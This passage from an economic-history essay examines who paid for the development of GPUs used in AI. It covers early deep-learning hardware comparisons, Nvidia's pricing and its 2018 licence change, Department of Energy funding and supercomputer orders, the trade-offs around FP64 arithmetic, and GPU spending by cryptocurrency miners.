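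This criticism applies less to Raina and colleagues, who used a highly optimised CPU library and both of the processor's cores, than to Cireşan and colleagues. The latter wrote that using several cores was difficult and that vector instructions, which process four numbers at once, could speed up the program at most fourfold, so their CPU program probably used neither. A perfect program for their four-core processor might have run 16 times as fast, which would have cut the GPU's lead from 40 times to 2.5 times, the same as Intel's average. A real program would have gained less, because the training data did not fit in the processor's fast internal memory.

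An experiment in 2012 convinced most of the field. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network, now called AlexNet, that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million pictures. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

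Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so they put half of the neurons on each, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. Their paper does not report a speed-up over a CPU. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the available memory and by how long they were willing to train, and that they expected better results from faster GPUs and more data.

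### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve game cards

Google had meanwhile trained a large network without GPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores for three days. Their network had a billion weights and learned from 10 million pictures from YouTube videos. The pictures were unlabeled, but one neuron learned to tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, and another responded to cats.

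Coates, Huval and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia repeated the work on game cards in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). They put four GeForce GTX 680 cards in each server and trained a similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, on three servers in a couple of days. The network's best neuron for detecting faces was right 88.2% of the time.

| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
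|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Training time | three days | a couple of days |
| Best face neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% |

Google's experiment took 72,000 machine-hours and Stanford's took roughly 150, but the GPUs account for only part of that difference. If each of Google's 16,000 cores could do 10 billion calculations a second, a modest figure for the time, together they could do 160 trillion. Stanford's twelve game cards managed about 12 trillion with well-optimised code. Google's experiment had over ten times the computing capacity and still took at least as long, probably because its machines spent much of their time waiting for one another. Each copy of the network was spread over 169 machines, and five copies exchanged weights through central servers.

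Coates and colleagues avoided much of the wait for data to move between machines by using few machines and connecting them with InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers. They calculated that copying one gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU needed milliseconds to process a picture.

Using the cheap cards well also took expert programming. The team's first program ran at 300 billion calculations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then reached between 700 and 890 billion by grouping the neurons into blocks that took input from the same part of a picture, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication. With all 16 of their servers they trained a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, though it recognised faces, bodies and cats slightly less well than the smaller one.

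Neither paper gives a cost in dollars. The usual figures, about $1 million for Google's system and $20,000 for Stanford's, come from the press, including The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which credited them to Wired. The $1 million figure looks too low as a purchase price, since it works out to only $1,000 per 16-core machine, less than Intel charged for one of its best six-core processors. Google also did not buy the machines for a three-day experiment and could use them for other work afterwards. A later Wired article, quoted in Durusau's *You Don't Have to Be Google to Build an Artificial Brain* (2014), put the number of machines at 16,000, apparently by confusing machines with cores.

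### What a dollar bought in 2010

List prices from 2010 give a cleaner comparison. Nvidia launched the GTX 580 in November of that year at $499, according to Smith (2010), in *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*. Its 512 calculating units ran at 1,544 megahertz, and each could do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick:

512 × 1.544 billion × 2 = 1,581 billion calculations per second

The professional card of the same generation was the Tesla C2050, which Nvidia (2009) priced at $2,499. Nvidia (2010) gave its peak speed as 1,030 billion calculations per second. HPCwire's *Intel Ups Performance Ante with Westmere Server Chips* reported a price of $1,663 for Intel's six-core Xeon X5680 server processor. Its cores ran at 3.3 gigahertz and could each do eight calculations per clock tick, or 158 billion per second in total.

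The table also includes the GTX 480, the game card that the GTX 580 replaced, at its earlier price of $499. Speeds are theoretical peaks in billions of calculations per second, and speeds per dollar are in millions.

| | Price | 32-bit speed | 32-bit speed per dollar | 64-bit speed | 64-bit speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 580 | $499 | 1,581 | 3,169 | 198 | 396 |
| GeForce GTX 480 | $499 | 1,345 | 2,695 | 168 | 337 |
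| Tesla C2050 | $2,499 | 1,030 | 412 | 515 | 206 |
| Xeon X5680 | $1,663 | 158 | 95 | 79 | 48 |

For the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks used at the time, the GTX 580 delivered nearly eight times as much speed per dollar as the Tesla card and 33 times as much as the Xeon. Two GTX 580s cost about $1,000. Matching their peak speed would have taken three Tesla cards for $7,500 or twenty Xeons for $33,000.

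These ratios slightly overstate the game card's advantage. Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 GF110 Fermi Video Card Review* (2010) found the cards on sale for $550 to $590 on launch day, which lowers the figure to between 2,700 and 2,900 million calculations per second per dollar. AlexNet's cards had 3 GB of memory instead of the standard 1.5 GB and probably cost more. A graphics card also needs a computer around it, though so does a Xeon. Adding one GTX 580 to a $1,000 computer would give about 1,050 million calculations per second per dollar for the whole machine, and adding a second would raise that to nearly 1,600. Coates and colleagues also found that peak speeds are harder to reach on a GPU than on a CPU.

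The GTX 480 game card and the Tesla C2050 are the best pair to compare because they used the same chip. Nvidia enabled 480 of the chip's 512 calculating units in the game card and 448 in the Tesla. The Tesla had twice as much memory and could correct memory errors, which matters in a simulation that runs for weeks. It also did 64-bit arithmetic at half its 32-bit speed, while Nvidia limited the game card to an eighth. Even so, the game card offered more 64-bit speed per dollar.

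Gamers and professional buyers also shared the cost of fixing that chip. The first version ran hot and was hard to manufacture, so Nvidia redesigned it and launched the new version in the GTX 580. The following year it put the same design in a professional card, according to TechPowerUp's *Tesla M2090*.

### The licence of January 2018

Price discrimination means charging two groups different prices for similar goods, according to what each is willing to pay. It works only if the seller can keep the customers who pay more from buying the cheap version. Nvidia did this in 2010 partly by cutting the 64-bit speed of its game cards, which Smith called "artificial FP64 limitations". Many scientists needed fast 64-bit arithmetic, so they had a reason to buy a Tesla instead.

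Neural networks could run on 32-bit arithmetic, but so did games. Nvidia could not slow it down to put off AI buyers without also slowing down games, as bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explained. Nor could it raise GeForce prices without charging gamers more. AI researchers therefore kept buying game cards. *Hardware Guide* describes a machine that one researcher built in the mid-2010s with four of Nvidia's Titan X cards for about $6,000, when Nvidia charged $15,000 for its own ready-made deep-learning machine.

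Around New Year 2018, Nvidia changed the licence for the driver software that GeForce and Titan cards need. The Register (2018) found no datacentre restriction in a copy from 31 December 2017, but a few days later the licence stated that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". It exempted blockchain processing, which mainly meant cryptocurrency mining. Miners could therefore fill a warehouse with GeForce cards, but an AI company would break the licence by doing so. Nvidia had little reason to keep miners away from GeForce, since they were unlikely to pay the higher prices of its Tesla datacentre cards.

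Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centres, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Large groups of cards running day and night put unusual strain on cooling and power supplies, but mining does the same, so the exception for mining makes it hard to believe that this was the whole reason. The licence let researchers use a GeForce card in a desktop computer. TechRadar's *Here’s where Nvidia doesn’t want you to run its GeForce GPUs* noted that it was unclear how Nvidia would enforce the rule or whether a university's cluster counted as a data centre.

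### What AI buyers paid afterwards

When the licence changed, a high-end GeForce card cost about $700 and a Tesla V100 nearly $10,000, according to Morris (2018). Price discrimination explained only part of this fourteenfold gap. Unlike the Tesla C2050, the V100 had its own chip, with HBM beside it and special circuits for neural networks, so it cost more to make and did more work. But the licence removed the cheaper choice for buyers whose networks ran well on a GeForce card.

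Under Faulhaber's test, AI buyers' share of the costs lies between their incremental cost (what serving them added to Nvidia's costs) and their stand-alone cost (what serving them alone would have cost). By 2018, data-centre customers were almost certainly paying Nvidia more than their incremental cost, but it is unclear whether they were paying as much as their stand-alone cost. In fiscal 2018, which ended in the month of the licence change, Nvidia's gross profit from them would have covered a separate company's design costs only if that company had needed less than two-thirds of Nvidia's research spending.

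By fiscal 2024, Nvidia's gross profit from data centres was four times its entire R&D budget. A company serving only data centres would hardly have needed a bigger R&D budget than Nvidia's, so AI buyers were contributing far more than such a company would have had to spend on R&D. That doesn't necessarily mean they were subsidising gamers, though, because gamers could still have been covering the extra cost of serving them.

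The licence probably explains little of this increase. By the early 2020s the largest AI developers would have bought data-centre products anyway, because they wanted thousands of GPUs with HBM and fast connections between them, which GeForce cards did not offer. The licence mattered more to smaller companies and universities, which might otherwise have filled server rooms with game cards. Students using one GeForce card in a desktop computer still paid the same price as gamers.

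## Public research money and supercomputer orders

Government laboratories bought Nvidia's Tesla cards by the thousand several years before AI companies did. Public money also paid for some of the university research behind CUDA, and from 2012 the US Department of Energy shared the cost of developing new chips with the companies that would sell them.

### From stream processors to CUDA

In a 2026 *Communications of the ACM* article, William Dally and Pat Hanrahan traced GPU computing back to publicly funded research at Stanford University. Both have a stake in that account, since they led the funded projects and Dally is now Nvidia's chief scientist.

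Dally's group began designing a processor called Imagine in the late 1990s. It worked on streams, which are long series of similar items, such as the pixels in a video frame. A small program called a kernel did the same calculation on every item, and the chip handled many items at once. Moving a number to or from memory takes much longer than doing arithmetic on it, so Imagine kept each kernel's output on the chip for the next kernel to use. The group then designed Merrimac, a supercomputer made of stream processors, but never built it.

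Brook extended the C programming language with streams and kernels. The Stanford researchers first intended it for Merrimac and similar machines, and Ian Buck, a doctoral student of Hanrahan's, adapted it to gaming graphics cards. The defence research agency DARPA and the Department of Energy paid for much of this work, and graphics companies, including Nvidia and its rival ATI, also contributed.

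Buck told The Next Platform that the Stanford graphics team started looking at game chips in 2000. Games had begun to run a tiny program of four to eight instructions on each of a million pixels, sixty times a second. To use this for anything else, a programmer had to express the calculation as a drawing. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, the programmer stored each list as a picture and told the GPU to draw a rectangle of a million pixels. For each pixel, a program read one number from each picture and wrote the sum as a colour. With Brook, the programmer wrote a function that added two numbers, and the compiler produced the drawing commands.

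Buck took the work to Nvidia in 2004 and led a small team of hardware and software engineers there. In November 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA and the first chip to support it, the G80, which the company sold in the GeForce 8800 game card. Newton (2007) reported that in an early test at the University of Massachusetts, the new card combined flat X-ray pictures into a three-dimensional image in five minutes instead of five hours.

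A Brook kernel took in one stream and put out another, while CUDA let a program read and write anywhere in the card's memory and let small groups of calculations share data on the chip. Nvidia told customers at the time that its C compiler made the existing streaming languages obsolete. Stanford's main contributions to Nvidia were Buck's experience, the idea of dividing a program into kernels, and good evidence that scientists would use a GPU if they could program it in a familiar language. Dally joined the company in 2009.

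### What games would have done anyway

According to Newton, ATI and Nvidia were already making their graphics chips programmable so that games would look more realistic, in step with Microsoft's DirectX, the software that games use to control a graphics card. Older GPUs had separate circuits for moving the corners of shapes and for colouring pixels. DirectX 10 set common rules for programming both, so a chip could use a single pool of calculating units for either job, and CUDA programs run on that pool.

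*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) describes the same order of events, in which the chips became programmable as graphics advanced and scientists then found ways to use them. The abstract of *2019 IEEE Seymour Cray Computer Engineering Award* (2019), an award lecture at the supercomputing conference SC19, also starts with graphics hardware and reaches general programming languages only at the end.

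Nvidia and ATI both drew on work at Stanford, so neither case shows how far a company could have got without the university. ATI announced its own plan for general computing on GPUs in September 2006, six weeks before CUDA, but it had helped to fund Stanford's Brook. AMD, which bought ATI that year, also supported PeakStream, a start-up founded by a group from Stanford to write software for GPUs. Google bought PeakStream in 2007, according to the IEEE Computer Society.

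The argument that public money mattered is therefore weak for the calculating units, which gamers would have paid for anyway. It is stronger for the compiler and the extra circuits that CUDA needed and games did not. Someone would probably have built these eventually, since programmers were already struggling to run scientific work on game cards, but the timing mattered. Researchers who trained neural networks through drawing commands in 2005 gained little speed, while those who used CUDA from 2009 gained a lot. If a usable language had arrived two or three years later, the experiments that led to AlexNet in 2012 would probably have been delayed by about as long.

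### What scientists asked for

Once scientists could program GPUs, they wanted features that games didn't need, such as 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP64). A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, and a 64-bit one holds about sixteen. If a program adds 1 to 100,000,000 in 32-bit arithmetic, the result is still 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. A player would never notice such an error in the colour of a pixel, but in a climate model that repeats its calculations for weeks, the errors can add up until the answer is useless.

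Scientists also needed memory that corrects its own errors. If a single card has one damaging memory error every five years, its owner can ignore the risk, but a machine with 18,000 such cards would have an error about every two and a half hours. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, so the chip can find and correct a wrong bit.

A third need was fast links between chips. A weather simulation might give each GPU one block of the atmosphere. GPUs with neighbouring blocks then have to exchange the values along the shared edges at every step, so slow links leave them idle.

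AI developers later used two of these features heavily. They train large networks on thousands of GPUs for weeks, so memory errors are as much of a problem as in a simulation, and the GPUs constantly exchange data about the weights. But neural networks have almost no use for FP64. They tolerate rounding so well that developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

These features didn't help AI at first. The gaming cards that trained AlexNet had no error correction and slow FP64 arithmetic. The features became useful to AI only when networks became too large to train on a few cards in one computer.

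Scientists were also the first demanding users of CUDA's software. Buck's team wrote libraries of ready-made routines alongside the language, and early users in oil and gas, defence and academic research showed Nvidia what to improve. By 2015 the same team was writing libraries for deep learning.

### The Department of Energy's contracts

The Department of Energy runs laboratories that simulate nuclear weapons, materials and the climate. Around 2011 it wanted an "exascale" computer, one that could do a billion billion FP64 calculations per second, by about 2020. Its main worry was electricity. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in a 2012 presentation of a $150 million electricity bill for a machine that cost $180 million. The department set a limit of 20 megawatts, and in 2012 it began paying companies to look for designs that could meet it.

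| Programme | Year | Public money | Companies | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | $62.5 million | AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Whamcloud | Processors, memory, storage |
| DesignForward | 2013 | $25.4 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Links between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Memory and complete servers |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | Whole systems |
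| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Turning designs into products |

The companies had to compete for the contracts and pay at least 40% of the cost of the work. In return, they kept the patents and other intellectual property, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*. The Department of Energy (2017) put the total for PathForward at at least $430 million over three years, including the companies' share.

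Public money for all five programmes came to about $455 million, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion that Huang said Blackwell cost to develop. Nvidia received $12.4 million from the first programme over two years. That $6.2 million a year was equal to between 0.5% and 0.7% of the company's annual R&D spending, which was $850 million in fiscal 2011 and $1.36 billion in fiscal 2015. The department did not break down the PathForward awards by company when it announced them. An equal share would have been $43 million, about 0.6% of the $7 billion that Nvidia spent on R&D from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2020.

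The contracts mattered more to AMD, which was smaller and in trouble. The Next Platform's *AMD’s Long And Winding Road To The Hybrid CPU-GPU Instinct MI300A* (2024) describes how far AMD had fallen out of favour with data-centre buyers when the contracts began. AMD received $12.6 million from FastForward, $3.1 million from DesignForward and more than $32 million from FastForward 2, according to Guru3D. If FastForward 2 also covered two years, it was worth about $16 million a year, which was still less than 2% of AMD's annual R&D spending after that had dropped to about $950 million.

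According to Livermore's presentation, a company would take an award of under $20 million because research money is scarce inside companies and because supercomputers show early what other customers will want. Matthew Bolitho, a director of architecture at Nvidia, told the Exascale Computing Project that PathForward gave his team "a mandate to do work now" on technologies it had been considering for the future. His account suggests that the money affected when Nvidia did the work more than it changed the company's direction.

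*A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) is AMD engineers' own account of how they used public research money. They studied GPUs designed only for computing, without the circuits for colour and depth that a supercomputer would leave idle. AMD now sells separate lines of GPUs for games and for computing, and AI buyers use the computing line.

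The researchers also collected records of memory faults in working supercomputers, which AMD used to persuade memory makers to improve error correction in HBM3, a newer generation of HBM. The improvement became part of the industry standard, so it benefits AMD's competitors and the buyers of their AI chips too. Nobody has put a value on this spillover from public research.

Other projects failed or have not yet led to products. AMD spent years working on memory that keeps its contents without power and on putting processing units inside memory chips, but the first exascale machines used neither.

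The department did not set out to pay for AI. Loh and colleagues write that it wanted to avoid funding work that mostly benefited other markets. But it also wanted to buy chips from a normal product line, so they had to appeal to other customers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fast Forward* lists cloud computing and low-power devices among the likely beneficiaries.

### Orders for whole machines

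The laboratories spent far more on buying computers than on these contracts. The table gives the values that the Department of Energy, its laboratories and the manufacturers announced. These values cover the whole machine, including processors, networks, storage and some development work. Much of the money went to companies other than the GPU maker.

| Machine | In service | Announced value | GPUs |
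|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 2012 | about $97 million | 18,688 Nvidia K20 |
| Summit and Sierra | 2018 | $325 million | about 45,000 Nvidia V100 |
| Frontier | 2022 | over $600 million | over 37,000 AMD MI250X |
| El Capitan | 2024 | about $600 million | about 44,000 AMD MI300A |

The Titan supercomputer's cards would have cost $47 million at $2,499 each, the price of a Tesla C2050 in 2010. That was about 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue in those years, but it equalled 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2015, so a single laboratory's order was important to the data-centre business while it was still small.

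By 2018 the laboratories mattered less to Nvidia. If half of the $325 million for Summit and Sierra reached the company, that was just over 3% of its data-centre revenue in fiscal 2018 and 2019. The laboratories also bargained well, paying about $7,200 per V100 for the two machines, including processors and cables, when a V100 alone was priced at nearly $10,000. Large public orders gave Nvidia a reliable customer and some prestige, but they can hardly have paid for much of its research budget, which reached $1.8 billion in fiscal 2018.

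For AMD, the orders were proportionally much larger. Half the value of the Frontier and El Capitan contracts would be $600 million, compared with the roughly $1.55 billion AMD spent on R&D in 2019, when the department announced both. Only part of that revenue would have been profit, and AMD delivered the chips over several years. Still, the orders guaranteed buyers for two generations of AMD's large computing GPUs when few AI developers were using them.

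### El Capitan's chip and its AI twin

Under its first exascale contract, in 2012, AMD planned to put an ordinary processor, a GPU and fast memory in one package. The processor and GPU would share the memory, so programs would not waste time copying data between them. The first version stacked a processor on three layers of GPU. Later versions were too hard to assemble or cool, or placed the parts too far apart, so AMD used separate processors and GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer.

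AMD finally turned the plan into a product with the MI300A, which powers El Capitan. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) describes how AMD built it from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one chip, and used the same pieces to make the MI300X, an AI accelerator.

| | MI300A | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| GPU chiplets | 6 | 8 |
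| Processor chiplets | 3 | none |
| Base chiplets (links and memory connections) | 4 | 4 |
| GPU compute units | 228 | 304 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 192 GB |

AMD makes the MI300X by replacing the MI300A's three processor chiplets with two more GPU chiplets and using taller stacks of memory. Every type of chiplet in the MI300X is also in the MI300A, and the base chiplets have processor connections that the MI300X never uses. AMD had to design only the GPU and base chiplets from scratch, because it adapted the processor chiplet from its existing servers.

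The MI300X and El Capitan's version of the chip shared about as much as two products can. The extra cost of the MI300X was mostly assembly, testing and software, so by the incremental test AI buyers needed to cover little more than that. But the test works equally well in reverse. If AMD had designed the chip for AI first, El Capitan's version would have been the cheap addition, needing mainly an altered processor chiplet.

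AI had also shaped the design before it was finished. Smith and colleagues write that demand for machine-learning products steered AMD's plans for its second exascale generation. As a result, each GPU compute unit in El Capitan's chip could do the same number of FP64 calculations per clock tick as in Frontier's, but twice as many of the 16-bit matrix calculations used in neural networks (2,048, up from 1,024). AMD also added an 8-bit format that allowed 4,096 calculations per tick.

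The El Capitan order committed AMD to building a very large accelerator before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, though it did not pay for the MI300X in any simple sense. AMD had that chip ready to sell to AI buyers at the end of 2023. It reported more than $5 billion in data-centre GPU sales in 2024, over eight times the value of the El Capitan contract. Without the laboratories, AMD would probably have entered that market later or with a weaker chip. This is the best evidence that supercomputer orders helped AI, but it concerns the second-largest seller of GPUs rather than the largest.

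### Less FP64 for scientists

AI buyers now bring in so much more money than laboratories that chipmakers have begun to move away from a shared design for both. FP64 hardware takes up a lot of silicon. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, and an FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, compared with 11 in FP16, the 16-bit format. One FP64 multiplier therefore takes about as much room as 23 FP16 multipliers, which makes FP64 hardware an obvious thing to cut when designing a chip for AI buyers.

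*Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) compared four generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Jack Dongarra is a supercomputing researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his four co-authors work at Nvidia. Speeds are in trillions of calculations per second, and the last column shows the FP16 speed divided by the best FP64 speed.

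| GPU | FP64, ordinary units | FP64, matrix units | FP16, matrix units | FP16 ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.8 | none | 125 | 16 |
| A100 | 9.75 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H200 | 33.5 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 | 40 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |

Until the H200, Nvidia's chips got faster at scientific computing and AI at about the same rate. The B200 more than doubled the speed of AI arithmetic but reduced peak FP64 speed by 40%. Blackwell Ultra, a version that Nvidia sold from 2025, reduced FP64 speed much further, to a little over 1 trillion calculations per second. Rubin, the next generation, does 33 trillion, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*.

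Nvidia's answer is to imitate FP64 with the matrix units it builds for AI. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, cuts each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. The same trick works in decimal. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a device that can only multiply two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

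A chip can imitate one long multiplication by splitting each number in two and doing four short multiplications, which can be faster if the chip has enough fast short multipliers. Dongarra and colleagues split each number into seven pieces on a B200 and ran Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers. The imitation reached 68.4 trillion calculations per second, compared with 34.5 trillion for the chip's FP64 units, and used less energy per calculation.

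Linpack is close to the best case for the method because it consists almost entirely of multiplying large matrices. According to TechBriefly (2026), Nicholas Malaya of AMD said the method starts to break down in simulations of materials and combustion, where small errors have large effects. He also said it used about twice as much memory and did not follow every rule of the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. By November, AMD said the method suited less than 10% of supercomputing work and needed three times the normal amount of memory, according to *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026).

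AMD has a commercial interest in this comparison. Its MI430X, designed for supercomputers, should do 200 trillion FP64 calculations per second without emulation, six times as many as Rubin, according to AMD's (2026) engineering projections. Dataconomy reported that AMD is also trying out emulation on its own AI chips, and that Malaya suggested scientists agree on a set of programs to test the method fairly.

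Scientists disagree about the need for FP64 hardware. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN supercomputing centre in Japan, argued in 2026 that it is not always the best way to get 64-bit accuracy. He defended a newer form of the Ozaki scheme that uses 8-bit arithmetic, according to ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026) ("FP64 is not the Holy Grail"). Joseph George of AMD replied that industries which depend on simulation could not compromise on precision, according to TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026).

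Some programs can avoid most FP64 work. They solve a set of equations roughly in FP16, use FP64 to measure how far off the answer is, and correct it until the error is small enough. In tests on an A100, Dongarra and colleagues solved one large problem 4.4 times as fast this way.

Many other programs are limited by memory speed rather than FP64 speed. Adding two long lists of 64-bit numbers, for example, requires moving 24 bytes per addition, to read two numbers and write one. Rubin's memory can move 22 trillion bytes per second, enough for about 0.9 trillion additions, while its FP64 units could do 33 trillion. Six times as many FP64 units would not speed up such a program, but the faster memory that Nvidia builds for AI does, so scientists who run it still want the same improvement as AI developers.

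This may be why laboratories keep buying Nvidia's AI chips. In June 2026, Nvidia announced that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two American laboratories, including Los Alamos, would build their next machines with its Rubin chip (NVIDIA, 2026). The company stressed that Rubin has real FP64 units as well as emulated FP64.

In November 2026 Nvidia announced a separate chip for scientific computing, Deutscher (2026) reported in *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*. Nvidia plans to release it in 2028, a year after AMD's MI430X is due, according to Guyot (2026) in *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre*. If the chip reuses most of Rubin's design, laboratories will have to cover only a modest extra cost. A largely new design would add about $11,000 to the cost of each chip if the design cost $500 million, the figure industry experts gave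 Reuters for a custom AI chip, and Nvidia sold 45,000 chips, about as many as Summit and Sierra contain.

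## Cryptocurrency miners as buyers of GPUs

Between 2013 and 2022, cryptocurrency miners bought millions of gaming cards in three booms, each ending in a crash. By one estimate, they spent about $1.2 billion on Nvidia's products in the last nine months of fiscal 2018, a year in which Nvidia's data-centre sales were $1.93 billion. The miners' demand also raised the price of the cards that students and small laboratories used for AI.

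### Why Ethereum suited gaming cards

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a digital token whose users keep copies of one shared record of payments, called the blockchain. In proof-of-work mining, computers compete to add the next batch of payments to the record, and the winner receives new coins. Each miner combines the batch with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a fixed calculation, called a hash, whose output nobody can predict. Miners keep changing the number and trying again until one of them wins by getting an output below the network's current limit.

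A miner's guesses don't depend on each other, so a GPU can make many at once, just as it colours many pixels at once. *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023), a study of GPUs in mining and AI, dates the first GPU mining programs to around 2010. But Bitcoin's hash needs very little memory and is easy to build into an ASIC, a chip designed for a single task, and ASICs took over Bitcoin mining from 2013.

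Ethereum, a network launched in 2015 whose coin is called ether, used a hash that was harder to speed up with an ASIC. Each guess required 64 reads from random places in a data set of more than a gigabyte, far too large to fit inside a processor. Each read fetched 128 bytes, so one guess needed 8,192 bytes. Nvidia's GTX 1060, a mid-priced gaming card, could move 192 billion bytes per second, which limited it to about 23 million guesses per second, however fast its calculating units were. A company building an ASIC for Ethereum had to buy similar memory chips, so its product had only a modest advantage. Miners therefore kept using GPUs for ether long after they had stopped using them for Bitcoin.

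### Three booms

Much of the public information about miners' purchases comes from an investors' lawsuit against Nvidia, *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*. In a federal appeals court's 2023 decision in the case, Judge Fletcher wrote the majority opinion and Judge Sanchez wrote the dissent.

According to the investors, the first boom came in late 2013, when the price of Bitcoin rose steeply and some cards from AMD, which miners preferred, sold for three times their usual price. Five months after the peak, Bitcoin had lost more than 70% of its value and miners were selling used AMD cards at steep discounts. Bitcoin miners were already moving to ASICs, so many of the cards were probably used to mine Litecoin and other smaller currencies. The boom made little difference to AI, because deep-learning researchers mostly used Nvidia cards and AMD's research spending kept falling.

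In the second boom, the price of ether passed $400 in June 2017 and $1,400 in January 2018. This time miners also wanted Nvidia's GeForce cards. A former Nvidia account manager in China described orders of 50,000 or 100,000 cards, and one shop in Moscow sold 2,000 to a single customer. In May 2017 Nvidia introduced a card only for miners. It had the same processing power as a gaming card but no video functions, so miners could not later resell it to gamers. By November 2018 ether had fallen below $200.

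The third boom began in 2020, during a general shortage of chips. Rella cites an estimate that Ethereum mining made up as much as 35% of consumer demand for GPUs. Gordon (2022) reported in *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* that ether had lost 72% of its value between the start of 2022 and mid-June, and that miners were selling their cards. That September, Ethereum stopped using mining. It now picks who adds payments to the record from people who deposit ether as a guarantee, which takes very little computing.

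### Estimates for 2017 and 2018

Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build and distribute graphics cards. It can't easily tell who buys those cards in shops or what they use them for, as Borja (2026) notes in *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*.

Exact figures exist only for mining-only cards, because Nvidia recorded their sales separately from gaming. In August 2017, Jensen Huang told analysts that these cards had brought in about $150 million in the previous quarter and met "the large majority" of miners' demand. He added that small miners bought GeForce cards "here and there", according to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026). Sales of mining-only cards totalled $602 million from May 2017 to July 2018.

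The investors hired Prysm Group, an economic consultancy, to estimate how much more money miners had spent on GeForce cards. Prysm compared each quarter's peak number of guesses per second on the three most popular networks whose miners used GPUs with the previous quarter's peak. It assumed that new cards accounted for the whole increase. If every new card was a GTX 1060, miners would have added about 16.9 million of them. Prysm assigned 69% of the cards to Nvidia and multiplied that number by two-thirds of the list price, to allow for retailers' markup.

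The result was $1.728 billion, or about $148 for each of 11.7 million Nvidia cards. Subtracting sales of the mining-only cards left $1.126 billion that Nvidia had recorded as gaming revenue. The table shows Prysm's estimates in millions of dollars.

| Period | Mining-only cards | GeForce cards for mining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2017 | 150 | 199 | 349 |
| August to October 2017 | 70 | 229 | 299 |
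| November 2017 to January 2018 | 75 | 466 | 541 |
| February to July 2018 | 307 | 232 | 539 |
| Total | 602 | 1,126 | 1,728 |

Prysm's weakest assumption is Nvidia's market share. The 69% figure came from Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-card market, and covered August 2016 to January 2017, before the boom. The firm's model was proprietary, so outsiders could not check the figure. If Nvidia's share was 50%, Prysm's method gives $1.25 billion in total and $650 million for GeForce cards. Sanchez pointed out that the investors' first complaint had used a different source for the market share, yet Prysm's revenue estimate stayed the same when the investors replaced that source.

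Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. Any ASICs on the three networks would make it too high, because Prysm would have counted them as GPUs. Prysm also assumed that miners kept using every old card, so it left out any new cards bought as replacements, which would make the estimate too low. It also deducted 33% for retailers' markup, when the industry norm was under 10%. Deducting 10% instead would raise the total to $2.3 billion.

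In January 2019, RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the investors, estimated that miners had spent $1.95 billion on Nvidia products over the eighteen months from February 2017, including $1.35 billion on GeForce cards. The appeals court scaled the GeForce figure down to fifteen months and got $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's result. But the scaling assumes miners spent as much per month in early 2017 as they did later, when ether was far more valuable.

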